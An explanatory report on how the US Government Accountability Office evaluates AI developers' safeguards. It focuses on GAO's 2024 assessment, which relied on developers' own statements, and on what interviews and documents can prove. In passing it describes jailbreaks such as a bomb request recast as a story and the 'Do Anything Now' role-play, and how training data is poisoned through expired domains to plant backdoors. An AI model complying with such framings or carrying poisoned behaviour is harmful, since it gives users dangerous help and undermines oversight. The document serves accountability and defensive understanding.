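# How the US Government Accountability Office assesses AI developers' safeguards, and what its findings can establish

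## What is a congressional technology assessment, and what would it mean to audit an AI safeguard?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the US Congress's audit and investigation agency. Most of its work concerns federal spending and programs. Since 2023 it has also examined generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or video in response to prompts) and the private companies that develop it. Some of this work is published as technology assessments, which describe a technology and its effects and often set out options for policymakers. GAO's work on generative AI has repeatedly covered safeguards, which are the measures developers take to prevent harmful outputs, misuse or the disclosure of sensitive data, such as filtering data and banning accounts.

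GAO has published both descriptions of what AI companies say they do and results of its own tests. The two can look alike. To judge how far to rely on a finding, a reader needs to know whether it comes from a company's account or a GAO test, and exactly what GAO is claiming about the safeguard.

### GAO and the members it works for

GAO does most of its work under two statutes, according to its Congressional Protocols (2017), the rules it drew up with Congress for taking on work. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 allows it to investigate how the government receives and spends public money. Under the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, it evaluates government programs when either chamber orders it, when a committee with jurisdiction asks, or when the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, decides to. Federal agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their activities, but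 a commercial AI developer is not a federal agency. Before accepting any request, GAO considers whether the entity receives federal funds or the activity runs under federal law. How far it can compel a private company to cooperate is a separate legal question.

GAO gives first priority to mandates, which are work that Congress requires in a law, a resolution or a committee report. Requests from chamber leaders and from the senior majority and minority members of committees come second, and requests from individual members come last. According to GAO's *Resources*, an archived 2016 guide, a request letter gives some background, lists the questions the member wants answered and carries the member's signature. GAO designs its work to answer those questions.

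GAO generally accepts or declines a request within 10 business days. Once staff are free, a team spends about three months designing a method, according to the estimate in GAO's *The Report Process*. The requester can ask for briefings during the work. In an audit, the team then holds a closing meeting with agency officials to check its facts and sends the agency a draft. The agency has up to 30 days to comment, and GAO prints the substance of the comments alongside its view of them. The report usually follows about 14 days later.

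A requester may delay a finished report's public release for up to 30 days, but reports mandated by Congress are released immediately. Such a delay probably explains why GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the report on its covert tests of AI platforms, has a publication date of October 16, 2026 and a release date of November 18, though the gap is slightly longer than the limit.

GAO currently has no permanent head. Gene Dodaro retired in December 2025 and appointed the agency's chief operating officer, Orice Williams Brown, as acting Comptroller General. According to her official biography from GAO (2026), Congress proposes a list of candidates for the permanent post, the President nominates one of them and the Senate confirms the choice. On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), for the 15-year term.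 A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process, as Heckman reported in *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (2026).

The dispute is mainly about money. The Comptroller General can sue the executive branch for withholding funds that Congress has appropriated, and GAO has repeatedly found that the administration illegally withheld such funds. Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*, reported that Democrats view the nomination as an attempt to avoid oversight. By December 1, a committee had advanced Ueland, but Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping the nomination out of the Senate's single vote on a batch of nominees, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*.

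GAO's budget for fiscal 2027 is also unsettled. The agency asked for $860 million, 5.9% more than the year before, according to MeriTalk's report on Brown's April testimony. The Senate Republicans' draft bill would grant that amount, while the House Appropriations Committee's version would cut GAO's funding by 25% (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). GAO estimated that its work produced $62.5 billion in financial benefits in fiscal 2026.

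Staffing is more directly relevant to GAO's AI work. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that Brown told lawmakers shrinking resources and retirements had hit the information technology group "particularly hard". One of the two directors responsible for GAO's 2024 assessment of AI developers came from that group. GAO's summary page for the assessment now lists the other as a former director.

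### From the Office of Technology Assessment to GAO

Congress once had a separate agency for this kind of study. In the 1960s members complained that the President could call on the whole scientific community while they had no independent advice. Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

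Many readers found OTA's work balanced and authoritative. Critics said the reports took too long for the pace of legislation, some were biased, and above all, the office duplicated what others did or could do. In 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government, Congress stopped funding OTA, and it closed on September 29. Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so an appropriation could bring the office back. The House voted $6 million for that purpose in 2019, but the final act left the money out.

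OTA's critics had named GAO as one possible replacement. Congress directed GAO to run a pilot in 2002 and in 2008 provided up to $2.5 million for a permanent function. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, far fewer than OTA, although OTA's total includes much shorter documents. In January 2019, after a congressional conference report encouraged it to do so, GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140 (GAO 2019). The team also audits federal science programs (GAO, *Technology & Science*), so its reports can be either audits or technology assessments.

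CRS also works for Congress but does a different job. In a farewell text, OTA described CRS as a source of rapid information on legislative topics, GAO as an evaluator of ongoing programs, and itself as the provider of deeper technical analysis. GAO has since taken over much of that technical role. CRS's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still describes CRS's part in oversight as consultative support for members, committees and staff. A senator would normally ask CRS what current law requires of AI developers, but would ask GAO to question the developers or test their products.

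### What each kind of report promises

GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines a technology assessment as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed effects. An assessment explains how mature a technology is, what it might do, and which legal and ethical questions it raises. It may also offer policy options, which are actions that legislators, agencies, standards bodies or companies could take but that GAO does not endorse. Policy options differ from recommendations, which GAO addresses to an agency, and from matters for congressional consideration, which are GAO's formal suggestions that Congress act.

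In a performance audit, auditors work under government auditing standards and judge what they find, usually by comparing it with a criterion such as a legal requirement, an agency's own policy or a recognized good practice. If practice falls short, GAO recommends a remedy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), for example, found that agencies did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI, and concluded that they should. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, identified privacy gaps in federal AI guidance and called on OMB to act. Both reports concern federal bodies, and GAO can ask such bodies for records and address recommendations to them.

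GAO also publishes its work in short formats. It labels *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its report on how commercial developers train and deploy generative AI, a "Q&A Report" on the cover and a technology assessment in the text. The first term describes the format, which presents findings briefly under plain questions, and the second describes the type of inquiry. The report is 13 pages long and has no policy options. GAO also publishes even shorter explainers, such as its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) on malicious use, in which it concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place.

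For technology assessments, GAO follows its own Quality Assurance Framework, which requires evidence that is "sufficient and appropriate" for the stated objectives and a discussion of limitations. The evidence required therefore depends on the objective. Interviews with developers may be sufficient to describe what developers say they do, but they would fall well short of establishing that their methods work.

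EPTA's *Generative AI Technology Assessment*, a project listing from a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, gives the three key questions planned for GAO's 2024 assessment: which technologies make generative AI possible, what "best practices, constraints, and other factors" companies consider, and how companies collect, use and store training data. None of the three is about whether a safeguard works. GAO also changed "best practices" to "common practices" before publication. It needed to find a practice in the documents and interviews of several companies to call it common, but would have needed some evidence of results to call it best.

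### How developers build a model, and where safeguards sit

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer first gathers training data, the text and other material from which the model learns, from public websites, companies that license their archives and users of the developer's own products. GAO puts the amount at anywhere from millions to trillions of data points. Engineers filter this data and train the model on what remains. People then rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it further toward the ones they prefer. Staff and outside experts test the resulting model before the developer releases it, typically through a website or app where the company can screen prompts and answers and see how people use the product. The developer then repeats the process for the next version.

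An auditor could examine the text before and after filtering, the records of the training run, the test reports, the released product, or the log of banned accounts. Anyone can open an account and examine the product. The rest is in the company's files, and the public sees only what the company chooses to publish.

Developers apply safeguards at different points in this process. Before training, they can filter out material such as sites that collect personal information. Red teaming usually happens before release. People or programs try to make the model fail, for example by coaxing it into giving weapons instructions, so that the developer can fix the weakness. Red teaming offers no protection until the developer makes that fix, and experts told GAO that it does not always find a weakness or lead to a fix. After release, developers monitor for use that violates their policies and ban the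 users responsible, so they often act only after someone has attempted a violation.

### Four claims about one safeguard

The sentence "the developer removes personal data from its training text" can mean that the developer says it does this, that a removal process exists, that the process operates in practice, or that it works. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it and needs additional evidence. GAO calls the strongest one efficacy, meaning that the safeguard achieves its purpose.

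An auditor needs little more than a developer's statement to show that a safeguard is stated. The statement may be testimonial evidence, which is what people say in interviews or written answers, or documentary evidence, such as a model card (a developer's published description of a model, its tests and its limits). The auditor should still establish who made the statement, when, and about which model. The statement has some value because a customer or regulator can hold the company to it later, but it is not independent evidence that anyone has written the software for the safeguard.

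To confirm that a process for removing personal data exists, an auditor would ask for the filter's code, the written procedure, the list of excluded websites and the name of the person in charge. The code would also show what the company counts as personal data. A filter that looks for email addresses and telephone numbers would count as a removal process, but it would miss a paragraph that describes someone's illness and names the street where they live.

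To check whether the process operates, an auditor would look for evidence that the company ran it. A company can have a good filter and not have run it on the training data for the model it now sells, perhaps because a deadline was close or the data came from a new supplier. The auditor would want dated logs that link the filter to a particular dataset and the dataset to a particular model, with counts of what went in and what came out. The auditor would also check each data source separately, because a tool written for web pages may never have been run on licensed archives or user conversations. Uneven use is a realistic risk. In 2024 an expert told GAO, about a different practice, that developers may not use multi-disciplinary review teams for all of their models.

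Showing that the removal process works requires a measurement and a standard to compare it with. One measure is the catch rate, the share of personal details in the original text that the filter removes. This rate will differ by type of detail. An expert told GAO that an e-mail address may be easier to find and remove than an identification number. This is because an e-mail address has a recognizable form with an @ sign, while an identification number may look just like an order or part number.

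Suppose, for example, that a collection contains 10 million e-mail addresses and 10 million identification numbers, and that the filter catches 99% of the addresses and 60% of the numbers. It misses 100,000 addresses and 4 million numbers. The developer could truthfully advertise the 99% rate, even though the filter catches only 79.5% of the items overall and most of what it misses is the more sensitive kind.

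Nobody can read a whole training collection, so the auditor would have to draw a random sample of the filtered text and have people check it by hand. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* randomly chosen documents contain no personal data, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true share of documents with such data is below 3/*n*. For a sample of 300 documents, that limit is roughly 1%, so a collection of one billion documents could still include up to about 10 million that contain personal data. A larger sample narrows the range, provided the company lets the auditor choose the documents.

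Even a precise catch rate describes only the training text, but the public cares whether the finished model reveals anything from it. Models can memorize passages from their training data. A tester can check for this by giving the model the beginning of a record known to have been in the data and seeing whether the model completes it. One developer told GAO that it does this kind of red teaming for personal information. If the model doesn't complete the record, the filter may have worked, or the model may have memorized the record and a separate screen may have blocked the answer. To find out which, an auditor would need to test the model with the screen off, which requires the developer's cooperation, or compare it with a similar model trained on unfiltered text, which is expensive.

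An audit also needs a standard to judge against. A performance auditor reviewing a federal program can often take one from a statute, but for a commercial model someone first has to decide, for example, how many leaked identification numbers are too many. GAO reports a related complaint from researchers that AI benchmark results are hard to interpret without standards for evaluation. In its 2024 assessment, GAO wrote that it "did not evaluate the efficacy" of the developers' practices.

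Evidence about whether a safeguard works can sometimes come from outside the company. If a tester with an ordinary account gets a model to reproduce a private person's identification number from its training data, the removal process missed at least one record, whatever the company's logs contain. A tester who extracts nothing learns much less, because a different prompt might have succeeded. GAO also tested from the outside in its 2026 covert tests, though it was testing safeguards against helping to plan attacks.

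## What did GAO learn by asking eight AI developers about their safeguards?

GAO's fullest account of how commercial developers try to make generative AI safe is its technology assessment of October 22, 2024. Eight companies told GAO that they test models before release, monitor their use afterwards and take steps to protect personal data. GAO did not test whether these measures work. The assessment is mostly a record of what large developers were willing to say about their practices in 2023 and 2024, with some cautions from outside experts.

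### The request and the eight companies

On June 22, 2023, Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters, both Democrats, asked GAO to study the potential harms of generative AI and ways to reduce them. Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Senator Markey's office (2023) published their letter, which cites harms already in the news. For example, an eating disorder helpline had suspended its chatbot for giving harmful advice, and scammers were using AI to imitate people's voices. The letter ends with 13 questions on subjects ranging from data poisoning to human extinction. The senators offered to adjust the scope of the study with GAO's staff.

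GAO accepted the request by the end of that month and planned to meet congressional staff to discuss its approach, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. GAO eventually split the subject into four reports, and the October 2024 assessment was the second.

GAO did the work for that assessment between June and October 2024 and also drew on information it had gathered since 2023 for related work. It interviewed representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Staff also read the companies' model cards, white papers and guidance documents. For the sections on attacks, they used a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. GAO then sent a draft to subject matter experts and incorporated their technical comments.

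GAO chose the eight companies because of the generative AI they had built and because they had made voluntary public commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage AI risks. Developers that made no such commitments may do less to manage these risks, and the assessment includes no evidence about them.

The eight are also quite different businesses. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the first report in GAO's series, published in June 2024, lists 25 commercial models from the companies GAO met, none of them Nvidia's. By April 2024, five of the companies had models that generate images and four had models that generate video. The October assessment concentrates on text, so it contains little about how developers stop an image generator from producing, for example, a fake nude photograph of a real person.

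GAO attributes what it heard in the interviews to "one developer", "some developers" or "several" rather than to named companies, so readers cannot tell which company's documents to check a statement against. It also does not name its experts or report the interview questions, the number of interviews or the positions of the people who answered.

### Testing before release

GAO lists benchmark tests, multi-disciplinary teams, red teaming, monitoring after release, and privacy and safety policies as common practices. It identified them from the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI and the developers' own literature. It does not say how many of the eight companies follow each practice. GAO itself says that developers "use" these practices, but the details that follow mostly report what developers "state" or "told us", which better reflects what GAO knew.

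A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. Developers say they use benchmarks to measure accuracy, and GAO could partly confirm this from the results that some companies publish, which include scores on school admission tests such as the SAT. An expert told GAO that benchmarks can help quantify how harmful a model may be, but none of the five examples in GAO's table measures harm. They cover general reasoning, mathematical problems, grade school math, graduate-level questions and Python programming. A high score on any of these shows that a model is capable, which may make it more dangerous as well as more useful.

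GAO also reports researchers' concern that test questions can leak into a model's training data, in which case the model may score well by repeating answers from that data. Companies also decide which scores to publish, and GAO notes that they may include competitors' results to highlight where their own models do better. Benchmarks are the most publicly documented practice, but the ones GAO lists reveal very little about safeguards.

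GAO relies on the interviews for its account of multi-disciplinary teams. Developers told GAO that these teams evaluate models before release and may include the engineers who built the model, specialists in relevant subjects, lawyers and experts on the social effects of AI. Some developers said the teams look for sexual, graphic and other harmful content. GAO says an evaluation may lead a developer to delay a release or correct the model, but it gives no example of either, so readers cannot tell whether such a team has ever delayed a release. The only outside view comes from the expert who doubted that developers use the teams for all of their models.

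Developers also say they do red teaming, employing experts in cybersecurity, responsible AI development and fields such as law, education and health care to look for risks. Several said they test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, hacking ability, and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The 2023 executive order had singled out the same areas.

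GAO does not report what these tests found, how long they took or what result would have stopped a release. It adapted its diagram of the process using information from OpenAI. The diagram shows testers finding a flaw and the developer then repairing it, and a note adds the experts' caution that red teaming can fail.

GAO is more definite about privacy and safety policies, stating without attribution that developers "have created" them. It describes them as general internal guidance on using data, curating it (selecting and cleaning it for training) and preventing harmful outputs. It again relies on the companies for what particular policies contain. One developer said its training data policies emphasize diversity across gender, race and ethnicity. Another said it builds principles into its development process to ensure compliance with privacy, security and ethical guidelines, but GAO does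 not say what those principles are.

GAO says measures like the first "may reduce the likelihood" of harmful or discriminatory outputs. This is reasonable, but GAO offers no measurement to support it.

### Monitoring and defenses against attack

GAO also relies on developers' statements about monitoring after release. One developer told GAO that it collects information from users who break the rules and restricts their access. GAO does not report how many violations developers detected or how many accounts they closed. Those figures would show that monitoring takes place, but a large number of bans could mean either that the company catches most abuse or that there is a lot of abuse to catch.

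GAO devotes much of the assessment to the attacks that monitoring and red teaming are meant to address. In a prompt injection, a user writes text that changes how the model behaves. In GAO's example, a user wants to know how to make a bomb. The model would probably refuse a direct request, so the user asks for a story about how a bomb is built. A prompt injection meant to get around a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. In one popular version, "Do Anything Now", the user orders the model to play a character with no restrictions.

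This part of the assessment comes from NIST and experts rather than developers' own reports. The experts told GAO that attackers do not need advanced programming knowledge and may only need to be good at writing prompts. If so, a company can't protect its model just by watching for skilled hackers, because almost any user could be an attacker.

Developers say they try to prevent these attacks, mainly through red teaming and monitoring. One said it red teams continuously, blocks abusive prompts and bans abusive users. NIST suggests other methods: training the model further on human feedback, filtering instructions out of what users type, and using a second language model to detect attacks. GAO lists these suggestions but does not say which of the eight companies had adopted them.

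The assessment contains one piece of evidence that a safeguard had an effect. In a research paper, a developer showed that an earlier version of its model had allowed a certain prompt injection and that the current version identified the same prompt as prohibited content. This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than a statement that the company does red teaming, but it is a very small test. The developer selected the prompt, and a model that rejects one wording may accept another. GAO describes the comparison as an example and does not report any attempt to repeat it.

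GAO treats data poisoning separately. In this attack, someone tampers with the training data to change how the finished model behaves. Dataset publishers often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and some of the domains later expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain cheaply and replace its contents, and any developer who then downloads the dataset will collect the attacker's text. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a particular pattern in the training data so that the model makes a chosen mistake whenever the pattern appears in its input. Poisoning is hard to detect because the datasets are huge and the changes can be subtle.

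GAO asks in a heading how commercial developers defend against data poisoning, but it does not attribute any defense to any of the eight developers it interviewed. Instead, it explains that dataset publishers can provide a way to check the addresses on their lists, and it names general measures such as cleaning data, limiting who can access it and monitoring for problems.

### Training data and personal information

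GAO mostly describes where training data comes from without attributing the information to developers. Developers scrape public material, including online encyclopedias, books, code and social media posts. They also want data from other companies, particularly long pieces of writing and conversations that are not easy to find online and that capture human emotion. GAO says companies may also collect their own users' prompts, account details, IP addresses, locations and records of interactions with the service. Some companies stated that they use this information to improve their products and let users opt out, but GAO does not say what happens to data collected before a user opts out.

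GAO's descriptions cover the industry as a whole, and the developers told it little about their own models beyond what they had already published. Many said their training data consists of publicly available information from the internet, which rules out almost nothing. It also doesn't show whether the data is copyrighted, because material that anyone can read online may still be under copyright. Developers had not disclosed how much copyrighted material they used, and some argued that using it was lawful as fair use. An expert told GAO that transparency about training data had worsened over time and that the information in model cards fell short of guidelines researchers had proposed.

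GAO states as fact that developers "are taking measures" to protect sensitive data through privacy evaluations at various stages of development, but it does not describe any of these evaluations or say who carries them out. It then says that developers "can" filter their training data before they use it, which means only that the option exists. GAO is also inconsistent about what developers filter out. The assessment gives sites that collect personal information as an example of "sensitive content", while the summary page gives the same sites as an example of "harmful content". These kinds of content need different filters, and a company could have a good filter for addresses but none for hate speech, or the reverse.

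The remaining evidence on personal data comes from two companies. One is the developer that tests its model for memorized personal information. The other told GAO that it uses "advanced security measures" to keep data interactions secure and isolated. An auditor would need to know what those measures are before checking that claim.

### What GAO did not evaluate

GAO comments twice on its ability to judge these practices, first on page 2 of the assessment, just before it lists the common practices. Developers had published documentation and spoken to GAO about the practices, but GAO wrote that "we did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices" and that their efficacy "may not be fully known". As support, it noted that developers say their models are not fully reliable and warn users against blindly accepting the answers.

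The comment applies to the whole list, from benchmarks to policies, and describes the scope of GAO's work. GAO does not say that it tried to evaluate the practices and failed, or that any company refused to let it. The senators had asked in their letter about practices, disclosures and options for reducing harm, all of which GAO could describe without measuring results.

The second comment, on page 10, concerns how developers curate training data to comply with their internal policies on trust, privacy and safety. Developers had not shared these processes and maintained that their training data was proprietary. Without detailed information, GAO wrote, "we cannot evaluate the efficacy of those processes". The change from "did not" to "cannot" is important. With more time or a different assignment, GAO might have been able to test some of the common practices, for example by trying jailbreaks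 on public products. It could not have judged the data curation that way, or even checked whether the companies were following their own rules.

A hurried reader could miss both comments, because neither the key takeaways on the first page nor the summary on GAO's website includes them. GAO does mention in the summary that developers disclosed little about their training data and that their models remain open to attack. But it begins the summary by stating that developers use several common practices "to facilitate responsible development", and a congressional aide who read no further could easily assume that GAO had found the practices effective.

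GAO's evidence is stronger when it describes failures, because companies have little reason to invent them. Developers acknowledge in their white papers and model cards that, despite their efforts, their models may give incorrect answers, show bias or succumb to attacks. GAO also observes that developers may not advertise these limits and may focus on new capabilities when they release a new version. It warns that a model can be more reliable for some purposes than others, and that users may rely on it where it is especially weak.

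### An account of 2023 and 2024

GAO described developers' practices in 2023 and 2024, which may have changed by late 2026. GAO's June 2024 table includes GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which their developers have since replaced with newer models. Red-teaming results for an old model do not carry over to its successor, so developers have to repeat the tests for each new model.

Several of the five benchmarks that GAO listed are also out of date, because leading models now answer nearly all the questions correctly and developers need harder tests to tell one model from another. The policy background has changed as well. In January 2025, as GAO recorded in the last report of the series, President Trump rescinded the October 2023 executive order, which was one of GAO's two sources for deciding which practices were common.

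### How GAO answered the senators' 13 questions

The other reports in the series cover parts of the senators' letter that the October 2024 assessment does not. The June 2024 report explains how generative AI works and what companies sell. GAO prepared it between July 2023 and June 2024 and interviewed the same eight companies. GAO cautions that it did not independently confirm the capabilities the report describes for software engineering, business, education and health care. The April 2025 report, which GAO had worked on since November 2023, is a technology assessment of environmental and human effects. Senator Markey's office (2025) presented that report as a response to the 2023 letter. The July 2025 report is a performance audit of how federal agencies use generative AI.

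The table lists the 13 questions alongside what GAO published. "No clear answer" means that neither 2024 report answers the question and GAO's summary of the April 2025 assessment does not mention it.

| What the senators asked | Result | What GAO published |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do developers document and disclose their training data and model designs? | Partly | GAO, October 2024: little disclosure about data, with no comparison of companies |
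| 2. What should developers disclose about testing and auditing, and do they? | Partly | GAO, October 2024: types of test, but no check on each company's disclosures |
| 3. Does commercial pressure reduce the time for testing before release? | No clear answer | Nothing on the length of testing |
| 4. How can developers protect training data against poisoning? | Answered in general terms | GAO, October 2024: methods of attack and possible defenses |
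| 5. When can people extract private training data from a model, and what can prevent it? | Partly | GAO, October 2024: filtering and tests for memorization, but not the conditions for extraction |
| 6. How do prompt injection and jailbreaking work, and what can counter them? | Answered in general terms | GAO, October 2024: examples, developers' statements and NIST's suggestions |
| 7. How do developers prevent the theft of trained models? | No clear answer | One developer's general statement about data security |
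| 8. How do models depend on data workers, and how does harmful material affect those workers? | First part only | GAO, June 2024: people rank a model's outputs to improve it |
| 9. How does generative AI harm vulnerable groups, such as children, and what are providers doing about it? | No clear answer | General risks, but no findings for particular groups |
| 10. What are the environmental effects? | Partly | GAO, April 2025: estimates, limited by what companies report |
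| 11. What is known about federal agencies' research on generative AI and use of it? | Answered on use | GAO, July 2025: a count of uses at 11 agencies |
| 12. Which frameworks guide federal agencies? | Answered | GAO, July 2025: the frameworks and guidance that 12 agencies use |
| 13. Could more powerful AI cause injury, death or even human extinction, and how can people address such risks? | Partly | GAO, October 2024: several developers say they test for weapons-related risks and autonomous replication |

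GAO's answers were clearest on attacks, which NIST had already described in a technical publication, and on federal agencies, which have to keep records. For the July 2025 audit, GAO used the lists of AI uses that agencies must submit to the White House budget office. It checked the lists for duplicate and missing entries and asked the agencies to confirm which uses involved generative AI. It reported that generative AI uses at the 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. These numbers still came from the agencies, but GAO had checked them and could explain how. It had no comparable list of developers' safeguards.

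The April 2025 assessment has the same weakness as its predecessor. 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water* reports that GAO interviewed officials, companies and academic researchers, held a meeting of experts and reviewed existing literature. GAO found that companies generally do not report details of the energy and water that generative AI uses. It cited an estimate that all US data centers used about 4% of the country's electricity in 2022 and might use 6% in 2026, but generative AI's share was unclear.

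Akin's *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) lists the five risks that GAO identified under human effects: unsafe systems, lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. GAO wrote that definitive statements about these risks are difficult to make, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because private developers do not disclose some key technical information. Disclosure alone would not fix developers' limited ability to anticipate safety problems. According to the passage that MeriTalk quotes, that limit exists because even the designers of these systems do not fully understand how they generate outputs.

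The April 2025 assessment gives policymakers several options. They could encourage developers to adopt acceptable use policies and to apply existing frameworks for managing AI risks, including GAO's own. They could also support the sharing of best practices and the development of standards, or leave current efforts as they are. GAO warns that internal testing and independent reviews under the risk management frameworks may be insufficient, costly and slow.

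Some of the gaps in the series may be deliberate, since the senators had offered to adjust the scope and GAO had planned to discuss it with their staff. But the answers to the questions about commercial pressure and stolen models help determine whether safeguards can be trusted. A developer with a capable red team may give it four days to test a model before launch. Safeguards that a company builds around its product, such as screening prompts and banning users, do nothing once a thief runs a copy of the model elsewhere. In the October 2024 assessment, GAO reports that evaluations may lead developers to delay a release, but not how much time any of the eight companies allowed for testing.

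## How much can interviews and company documents prove?

GAO's 2024 account of the eight developers is based almost entirely on statements from their representatives and on company documents. GAO's rules on how far auditors should trust such material explain why the account is good evidence for some claims and almost no evidence for others.

### GAO's rules for evidence

Auditors of federal, state and local programs follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The current edition applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. Its central rule on evidence is that auditors must have enough (sufficiency) and that it must be good enough (appropriateness).

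*Requirements*, GAO's online text of its rules on evidence, explains when evidence is sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Appropriateness covers relevance, validity and reliability. Evidence is relevant if it has a logical connection to the question, valid if it represents what it is supposed to represent, and reliable if repeated measurement gives consistent results or other evidence supports it.

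Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model refuses to help people build weapons. The model's score on a grade school math test may be reliable, since others can repeat the test, but it is irrelevant. The number of prompts the model refuses is relevant, but it may not be a valid measure, because a model that also refuses to help with harmless chemistry homework will have a high count. A company's statement that its model almost always refuses is relevant, but the auditor can't judge its reliability without seeing the tests behind it. GAO says that a large amount of evidence does not make up for a weakness in relevance, validity or reliability.

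Auditors also sort evidence by form. Besides testimonial and documentary evidence, they use physical evidence, which is what they inspect or observe themselves. An auditor-training page, Graduate School USA's *The Different Types of Evidence in Auditing and Legal Contexts*, calls testimony the least reliable type. GAO does not rank the forms so simply. It lists six comparisons that are "generally" true and warns that they do not settle the matter by themselves:

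- Evidence is more reliable if the organization has effective internal controls, meaning procedures that keep its operations and records in order.
- What auditors observe, inspect or calculate for themselves is more reliable than what they learn indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies.
- Testimony is more reliable from people who can speak freely than from people who may be intimidated.
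- Testimony is more reliable from an unbiased person with direct knowledge than from someone who is biased or knows only part of the subject.
- Evidence from a knowledgeable, unbiased third party is more reliable than evidence from management or others with a direct interest.

GAO had no source that was both well informed and disinterested. The developers' representatives probably knew far more about their companies' safeguards than anyone else GAO spoke to, but they had a direct interest in how GAO described those safeguards. GAO could put them at ease by leaving out names, but they spoke for their employers and still would not be free to criticize them. The outside experts had less reason to flatter the companies, but they also had less direct knowledge.

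Company documents have a similar problem. A model card counts as documentary evidence because of its form, but it is closer to a prepared statement, since a company writes it for customers, investors and critics. GAO notes in its handbook for technology assessments that administrative records are generally less prone to the biases of self-reporting than testimony is. An engineer's log of failed tests would be such a record, because the engineer needs it to be accurate to fix the model.

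Even working records can be wrong. In *Veterans Affairs*, Harris (2025) told a House subcommittee that GAO had checked the Department of Veterans Affairs' list of its AI uses and found that the department had left out some required information or supplied it incorrectly. GAO could identify the errors because the White House budget office had specified what the list should contain.

When officials of an audited organization supply information, GAO requires auditors to find out what those officials did to make sure it was reliable. Auditors may then need to test the organization's procedures, test the information directly or look for support elsewhere. If a developer said its red team finds serious flaws and its engineers fix them, an auditor could ask for the list of flaws, pick 20 and retry the original prompts, along with some reworded versions. The auditor could also ask management to confirm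 in writing that the list was complete, which would make someone answerable for the claim but would not be independent support for it.

When auditors can't get the evidence they need, they can look for other sources, change the audit's objectives, or limit their conclusions and explain the weakness. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* also require them to consider whether the lack of evidence is itself a finding. If a federal agency is required to keep test records and can't produce any, the missing records show a problem at the agency. But a private developer that withholds its records may only be protecting trade secrets.

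### How technology assessments differ

GAO produced the 2024 account as a technology assessment under its own Quality Assurance Framework, rather than as an audit under the Yellow Book. According to the handbook, GAO applies its standards of evidence to all its products, including technology assessments. The statements at the end of its technology assessments and audit reports are almost identical. In both, GAO says that it has enough appropriate evidence to meet its objectives and a "reasonable basis" for its findings.

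In its 2024 assessment, GAO set out to show less than it would in a full audit finding, which has four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. In an invented example, the criterion might be that a model should comply with no more than 1 in 10,000 requests for weapons instructions. The condition is that it complies with 1 in 200. The cause is that engineers changed the model without updating its filter, and the effect is that some users received the instructions. The 2024 assessment describes conditions, mostly in the developers' words, and has no such criterion to compare them with.

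An audit does not always include all four elements. If the objective is only to establish the current state of a program, GAO lets auditors report just the condition. A report can therefore be called an audit even if nobody tested whether a safeguard works, so readers need to check its objective.

Before GAO publishes a report, the team identifies the source of all the information in the draft, and an independent analyst verifies those sources. GAO calls this indexing and referencing. This process makes it very likely that a developer told GAO what the report attributes to it, but it does not establish that the developer was right.

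### What GAO thinks an AI auditor should see

In 2021 GAO published an AI Accountability Framework for federal agencies "and other entities", with 31 key practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO based the practices on a literature review, interviews and a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofits, and it asked program officials and specialists to validate them. It wrote the framework before today's chatbots reached the public, but Harris still presented it to Congress as GAO's key practices in September 2025.

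The framework is a useful standard for comparison because it shows what GAO itself would want to examine. The table compares the framework with the material GAO says it obtained from the eight developers.

| Principle | What auditors should examine under the framework | What GAO had from the eight developers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Goals, assigned responsibilities, risk management plans and technical specifications | General accounts of policies and review teams |
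| Data | Sources, reliability, bias, security and privacy | High-level descriptions, without details of the datasets or how developers curated them |
| Performance | Defined measures, test methods and results, and whether the system is robust enough | Published benchmark scores and papers, and statements about red teaming |
| Monitoring | Plans, acceptable limits for changes in the model or data, and records of results and corrections | Statements that monitoring takes place, and one developer's account of restricting users |

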